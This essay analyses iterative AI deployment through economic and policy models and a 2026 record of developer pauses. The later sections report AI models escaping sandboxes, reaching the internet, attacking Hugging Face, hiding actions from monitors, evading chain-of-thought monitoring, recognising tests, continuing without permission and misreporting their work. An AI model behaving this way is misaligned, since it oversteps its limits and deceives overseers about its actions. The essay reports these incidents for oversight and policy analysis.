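They argue that institutions serve people partly because voters and customers have some direct control, and partly because governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In rich countries, roughly half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of it paid on wages. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise its money elsewhere and would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. This already happens in some states that live on oil revenue.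 Companies that no longer needed workers could also use their wealth to influence the laws, which would make it harder for people to regain influence through politics.

People would still have votes and property, and could use AI to defend their interests. That might be enough to prevent a gradual loss of influence if they acted early. But a person's employer may still save money by replacing them, however faithfully their AI assistant serves them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while employers and governments still needed most people, the loss of influence would probably stall too.

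Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but nobody has shown that it is already under way on the scale they fear. It would be hard to detect through iterative deployment, because a developer usually compares each system with the last one. Each release might please customers and do no measurable harm while slightly reducing people's influence. To notice the trend, somebody would have to compare the present with a fixed starting point, for instance by tracking how much public revenue still comes from wages or how many official decisions a person can still reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing the outcome would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation as well as more research.

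### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people tend to act too late. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay on the UCLA Law Review's website, gives a political reason for the second half of the dilemma. People and institutions adjust to a technology, and those who benefit from it resist efforts to control it. OpenAI met such resistance in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

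Defenders of early release can reply that wide use also creates the knowledge needed for correction and people who demand it. Refrigerators and spray cans had used CFCs for decades before chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs, two years after scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms, after a campaign by parents who had seen the effects at home.

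These cases show that a widely used technology can still be corrected, but not that it can be corrected quickly. The CFC treaty came 13 years after the warning, and Australian teenagers had been on social media for well over a decade before the country acted. The slow response to CFCs could still work because the ozone layer can recover over several decades. But a different AI model has recently taken the lead about every seven weeks, and some of AI's effects may be irreversible.

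Collingridge recommended technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply, and he wanted societies to keep alternatives available rather than try to predict every harm in advance. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units and expensive specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite his dilemma but engage much less with his remedies.

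Frontier AI does well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot's conversations ten days after launch, a correction that took very little effort. But the data centres behind such products cost billions and have few other uses. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity planning, in which planners build generously for expected demand and consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, so the forecast seems correct. AI companies could create a similar circle if they built computing capacity in advance and then had to find uses for it.

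Collingridge also thought societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Supporters of iterative deployment could cite him on that point, but he valued small steps because people could reverse them. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide which people a technology affects, or how the weaker ones could prevail.

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, gives governments similar advice. It argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep as many options open as possible. But keeping options open usually means giving up something now, and economists have a way to work out when that is worth doing.

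### The value of not committing yet

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness area when nobody knows how much future generations will value it. If the owners wait, they can still build after learning that it is worth little, but if they build first, they cannot restore it after learning that it was valuable. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. The OECD defines the resulting quasi-option value as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

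In an invented example, deploying an AI system yields 10 units of benefit now. In the second and final period, it yields another 10 with probability 0.8 or causes a permanent loss of 60 with probability 0.2. People who deploy it now cannot withdraw it later. A benefit counts the same in either period.

| Choice | Value now | Expected value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 | 6 |
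| Wait, and the truth emerges anyway | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Wait, but only deployment reveals the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a small reversible trial that reveals the truth | 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |

In the second row, people deploy later only if they have learned that the system is safe, so they get the 10 without risking the 60. In the third row, they have learned nothing by the next period. Deploying then would be worth −4 on average, so they don't deploy and get nothing. The quasi-option value of waiting is the difference between these rows, 8.

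A planner who ignored the chance to learn would compare 6 with 0 and deploy, while one who expected to learn the truth even without deploying would compare 6 with 8 and wait. They agree about the benefit, the possible loss and its probability, and disagree only about whether they will learn more by waiting.

Small changes in these numbers can change the answer. If the chance of loss were below one in six, deploying now would be better even if waiting were certain to reveal the truth. If the chance of loss stayed at 20%, waiting would be better only if it had more than a 75% chance of revealing the truth. "We should wait until we know more" is therefore a weak argument unless someone can explain how we would learn more.

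Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is reasonable for a forest, which scientists can study while it stands, but much more contentious for an AI system that nobody has used.

### Waiting decades for an answer

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption in a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. In their example, secondary schools that adopt language models might be unable to remove them even after discovering that they harm learning.

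In their model, "no news is good news". If a disaster is coming, it has a fixed chance *λ* of arriving each year, so every quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming at all. If the first estimate of the probability of a disaster is *μ*₀, the estimate after *t* quiet years is

*μ*(*t*) = *μ*₀e^(−*λt*) / (1 − *μ*₀ + *μ*₀e^(−*λt*)).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster and set *λ* at 0.05, so that a disaster, if there is one, arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore adopt it first, and the most dangerous sectors last.

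In the model, it is best to adopt the new technology very slowly. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and half of the sectors using the new one would be unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, so the possible harm also grows faster. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of it. Under their formula, the faster-growing technology should start spreading after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18, but after 30 years the faster-growing one should be in only about 14% of sectors, compared with 29% for the other.

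These periods depend heavily on the inputs. The 20% is double the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey, to cover misuse short of extinction as well. The example also assumes that the two technologies are equally good at the start, so nothing is lost at first by waiting. Some people already work faster with AI, which would be a reason to adopt it sooner in low-risk sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. In their model, damages are a multiple of economic output, which makes it a poor guide to human extinction.

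The case for regulation depends less on the exact numbers. If companies bear only part of the damage they cause, they will adopt the technology sooner than is good for everyone else. The government could correct this with a tax in each sector equal to the expected damage that companies ignore. If it could not tax each sector separately, it could ban the technology in the most dangerous ones until the risk was low enough.

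### When only use can teach

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gets a different result from Acemoglu and Lensman by changing their assumption about learning. They assume that people learn about the harm without adopting the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". Gans instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people using the technology. The table compares both cases with one in which the planner cannot learn at all. Here, an optimist would adopt AI on present evidence and a pessimist would not.

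| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may adopt some AI in order to learn |
| From time or laboratory work | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally important periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. Without learning, a planner should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can then reverse it, adoption is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. Between 25% and 40%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period in order to learn whether to continue.

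Gans's model puts OpenAI's feedback argument in mathematical form, and both depend on people surviving the harm and learning from it. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which a society would survive and could study. After a failed critical try, people would have no second period in which to apply what they had learned.

Developers can learn about AI both from its use and from research. OpenAI learned things about GPT-3 from its use that staff had not predicted, but researchers can also study existing models for years without releasing stronger ones, while continued use of those models produces more evidence. Laboratory work is weakest on effects that depend on how people respond to one another. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI makes it harder to assess pupils but may also give them new ways to learn, so a short trial could overstate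 either the harm or the benefit.

### Trials and speed limits

The small trial is the best choice in the worked example because people learn from it without committing themselves. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a regulator first decides whether a company may release a system immediately or must test it on a limited group, then uses the results to decide whether the company may release it more widely or must withdraw it. They find that this works better than taxing the expected harm, because the regulator cannot observe how dangerous the company believes its system is.

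They compare this to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos to selected partners. The comparison only partly fits, because Anthropic chose to restrict access and no regulator decided what would happen next. The model also allows for early effects to differ from long-run ones, which is a problem with any short trial.

A trial is worth 10 in the example only if it catches every harmful system. If it misses one in three, and people deploy whatever passes, its value falls to 6, no better than deploying at once. The same is true if one in three harmful systems escapes from the trial and causes the permanent loss anyway. Both risks are real, since GPT-6 Astra often recognised that it was being tested, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

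The larger the possible loss, the more accurate the trial must be. With a loss of 60, a trial is better than waiting for the truth to emerge as long as it misses fewer than one harmful system in six. With a loss of 600, it must miss fewer than one in 60. So a testing method that is good enough for an ordinary chatbot may be much too weak for a system that could do permanent, large-scale damage.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people learning both by expanding a technology and by waiting. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may expand the technology in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. In their model, this limit gives the best result a regulator can guarantee without knowing what the company knows.

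In the model, the company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from harm, so it usually wants to go too fast. If even this company goes slower than the limit, it probably has information that justifies caution. The regulator then has no reason to speed it up, so the rule only needs to set a maximum speed. It is also the only rule this good that the regulator would still want to enforce later, so companies cannot expect the regulator to relax it.

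Such a limit would be difficult to set for AI, because the regulator has to measure how far the technology has expanded and much of the important use may happen inside the companies. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for side effects that appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a long time. Dependence is probably one of them, since neither a brief release to millions of people nor ten years of use by a hundred would reveal it.

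These models make the disagreement over iterative deployment more precise. OpenAI's position is close to Gans's reversible case, whereas MIRI expects the decisive lesson to come only when nobody can undo the harm. People with either view can agree on how likely a disaster is. To change each other's minds, they would need evidence about where information comes from and what people can undo.

### The cost of delay

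Waiting also causes irreversible losses, because people who die before a cure arrives cannot benefit from it. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that each year of delay also prevents a vast number of future lives, because advanced technology could let enormous numbers of people live happily across the reachable universe. But he concluded that people who want the greatest total happiness should still put safety before speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

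The conclusion changes if only people alive today count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. In his simplest model, superintelligence that went well could extend people's remaining lives from about 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy even if the chance of everyone dying were 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

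That comparison is between launching superintelligence and never having it, so it is little help in deciding whether to wait. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If only present lives count, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a year's delay is worth it if safety work during that year lowers the chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Early on, a year of good research might easily achieve that. Once safety progress slowed, further waiting would lose more lives than it saved. This rough calculation leaves out people not yet born, whose interests would justify waiting much longer.

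A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to quote Bostrom's paper as vague support for acceleration, although its calculations set aside almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complex moral view and would not endorse that part by itself. This did not reassure the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

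In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is often to move quickly until AI reaches human-level ability and then pause briefly before full deployment. Researchers could learn a great deal during the pause because they could study the actual system before everyone was committed to it. But the system's owners would have to leave their most valuable product unused just when rivals were close to building their own. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm.

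## Can developers slow down or stop when they find a fault?

Bostrom's pause is hypothetical, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped planned work more than once in 2026, at some loss to themselves. How long they stopped and who made them stop matter for the feedback argument, because finding a fault doesn't protect anyone if the work continues anyway.

### What stopped in 2026

| Date | What the company stopped | For how long | Preceding event | What followed |
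|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | OpenAI: staff access to its long-running model | Unknown | The model got around its limits in internal use | Limited access returned, with new monitoring |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | The run went ahead |
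| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Claude's breaches of three organisations | Unknown |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | Training resumed without live internet access |
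| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI kept the base model for further training |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | None | Start planned for January 2027 |

In every case, the company itself made the decision. None of these decisions took away a model that the public was already using.

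OpenAI's July announcement concerned a single model, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. The August pause went further, with OpenAI moving resources from frontier training to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

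More is public about the September pause than about any other. An agent in training had used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to put questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look into it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the task after two and a half hours. OpenAI had become much faster at acting on its own warnings since June, when staff saw an alert and let the agents carry on.

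During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors. The exercise also benefited people outside the company by uncovering a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the world's web software relies on.

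OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, after training had already been running again for 22 days, twice as long as the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked this claim.

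In November, OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It runs inside the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function, but somebody still has to give the order.

The cancelled release differs because tests caught the fault before it reached any customer. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

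Cancelling the model probably didn't cost OpenAI very much. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and OpenAI hoped to train new models from the cancelled model's base. Altman presented the cancellation as routine, since users would not have liked the model. OpenAI published a safety report for another model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, according to the company's *Safety* page.

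Anthropic's delay in November is the only entry not prompted by a fault. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, so delaying it delays every later stage. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

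### Who can say no

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says it reviews a model and its safeguards before moving the model from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may halt training or cancel a release.

OpenAI's safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because, it says, alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation no longer protects much. OpenAI therefore tests alignment before staff start using the model, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions to see how the new model would behave. Before a public release, it also brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

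Treating use by staff as a deployment with its own review closes a real gap, because the long-running model did its limited damage without ever being on sale. But the strength of a review depends on who can act on it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The leaders who can stop a release are also responsible for the revenue it would bring.

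In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By 19 August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that OpenAI considered the framework outdated and would rewrite it.

One likely addition is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer claims that a training run cannot harm anyone outside the company. The developer might divide this claim into two parts, that the model cannot reach the internet and that a monitor would notice if it did. Attempts to break out would test the first part, and the share of staged escapes that the monitor caught would test the second. A reader could then see which evidence the conclusion rested on. In September, a single wrong network setting would have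 refuted the claim about the internet, but the claim about the monitor would have held up fairly well.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The guidelines ask for written dissents, in which staff imagine beforehand how a run could go wrong, and for the ability to pause or return to an earlier version.

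The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve each run. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single layer of management decides. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it, much as aviation learned to count near misses. The larger difference from aviation is that OpenAI would have to convince three of its own senior staff rather than a regulator.

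### Promises that depend on rivals

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies tend to share. A company typically promises to stop if a dangerous ability appears before the company can contain it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made such promises depend partly on what other companies do.

In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, The Decoder reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions would limit how far OpenAI could lower its standards, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

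In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace.

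The headline of Transformer's article, *The end of voluntary pauses*, proved premature. But Anthropic's delay in November is consistent with the new policy, because Mowshowitz had judged in late September that Claude Opus 5.5 put the company clearly ahead at the top end, and a leader gives up less by waiting than a developer that is behind. Neither company's rule does much to restrain a developer that has fallen behind, even though such a developer has the most to gain from cutting corners.

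### Why stopping alone is hard

When a company pauses, its rivals gain on it, and AI may soon help them gain faster. OpenAI says that its agents already do about three days' work for each day worked by its human researchers, according to Rodriguez's account for 80,000 Hours. If a rival's AI could do research five times as fast as people do now, the rival would make 55 days of progress at today's rate during an 11-day pause, which is longer than a new model usually stays in the lead. Progress would also be hardest to follow at that point, when a pause would set a company back the most.

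Whether companies can escape this problem depends on what each would do if it knew the others would stop. Suppose two companies each choose between pausing and racing. If both pause, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A company that pauses alone gets 0. That leaves what a company gets if it races while the other pauses.

If that number is 2, each company would rather pause than race ahead while the other pauses. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so pausing is better when *q* is above one half. The companies then mainly need a way to see what each other is doing.

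If the number is 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*q*, which is more than the 3*q* from slowing down, whatever the rival does. That would still be true if the company could see its rival's laboratory, so only a penalty for racing would help.

Altman and Brockman describe something close to the first situation. OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This may well be sincere, but a company that intended to race would also have good reason to say it. Most proposals from 2026 begin by letting outsiders see more, and some add penalties.

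### Proposals for slowing together

In late July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted a slowdown to be possible later but did not call for one now.

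Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. According to a count by Andrew Trask, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including its DeepMind laboratory. The total was only about 4%, but the share was much higher among senior researchers. SpaceX's AI company, xAI, was notably absent.

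Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, the companies would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them what he called "employee-like access".

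OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, gives less than that to the four organisations it covers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo and METR will look for models that work against their developers and for gaps in monitoring, Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, and Transluce will check OpenAI's own alignment tests. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

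The contracts don't let evaluators stop a training run, but they still give them some power to embarrass the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If employees tell Apollo something it cannot establish independently, Apollo may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that.

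Amodei asked for that power in the sequel to his essay on 30 November. He wants a law under which companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties test it. A regulator could then block the model's training, use by staff or release. He also wants limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

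Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal for capability thresholds. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute within one company, but Pachocki conceded that it is difficult to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on its puzzle games tripled when OpenAI changed two settings that would not have affected its perplexity.

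Any threshold of this kind also depends on good safety tests. Rodriguez compares checkpoints to making a builder prove that a skyscraper is sound before adding floors. She likes the idea because the delay lasts only as long as the problem. But she points out that a model reaches a checkpoint only when it is already close to dangerous, and that it may pass by recognising that it is being tested. A cap on the computing power used for training would take effect earlier, but it would gradually weaken as better algorithms let companies get more capability from the same chips.

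Several bodies might write or enforce the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards organisation by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including those three, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but OpenAI cited it as a reason for admitting the evaluators.

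Courts could act without the companies' agreement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked in September for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called 80 incidents of loss of control. OpenAI told Florida that it would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break competition law, and a law or court order would remove that obstacle.

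Yudkowsky and Soares consider all of this far too weak. In their 2025 book, they call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Governments would monitor any collection of advanced chips above a threshold, which might be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and would restrict research into more efficient training. The signatories would be prepared to use force against a data centre in a country that refused to comply. Yudkowsky and Soares propose this because they think one unsupervised project anywhere could kill everyone. Their plan would require rival powers to trust one another's inspectors more than they have been willing to on most other matters.

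### The case against slowing down

Opponents worry most about rivals abroad. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, and the gap between leading American companies at a few months. His six-week delay would therefore use up between about 12% and 23% of the American lead if Chinese developers kept going. A country could keep its lead through one such delay fairly easily, but a series of them would let developers who had not agreed to any of these precautions build the most capable systems. This objection is strong against a long national pause but much weaker against better security, because a rival that stole the weights would close the gap at once.

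Others fear that people would misuse the power to slow AI down. A government that licenses training runs could favour friendly companies or deny capable models to its critics. The companies founding the standards body are also among the few that could easily afford to meet demanding standards. LeCun's fear of centralised control applies especially to a worldwide halt. Requiring companies to disclose incidents would give officials much less power than letting them forbid research.

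Some of the letter's signatories share these doubts. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI says he doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become sprawling or excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned response would still be better than a panicked one.

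The longer a slowdown lasts, the more benefits people forgo. OpenAI's customers lost very little in those 11 days in September, and those who would have used GPT-6.1 Astra still had GPT-6 Astra. An indefinite halt would cause the far larger losses from delay that Bostrom tried to weigh.

### How much did the pauses correct?

Defenders of iterative deployment can point to much in this record. OpenAI responded more firmly to a small breach in September than it had to a larger warning in June. It used the pause to find previously unknown flaws, and a week after the pause began, it cancelled a major release because of its own tests. The events preceding these decisions also became less serious over the year. The August pauses came after an attack on another company, but by November Anthropic was delaying its next model without any incident.

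Critics can point out from the same table that no known pause lasted longer than a few weeks, and that each company could have ended its pause whenever it liked. Most of the stoppages also followed harm or misconduct that safeguards had failed to prevent. Rivals kept working throughout. For example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. An 11-day pause is long enough if the fault takes 11 days to fix, but outsiders mostly had to rely on the company's word that it had fixed the fault.

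The record is therefore reasonable evidence that developers will stop when they find a specific fault that they can fix quickly and without losing too much. It contains no case in which a company gave up its lead, or held back for many months because nobody knew how to solve a problem. Critics expect more capable systems to have faults that nobody knows how to fix, and neither the clause in OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's revised policy would require a company to wait for a solution while its rivals went ahead.

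GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, is a partial test of whether stopping led to a repair. OpenAI released it after finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, so the company seems to have undone much of the deterioration. But Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI admitted the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Dishonest reporting was one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. It was the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for helping AI to improve itself.
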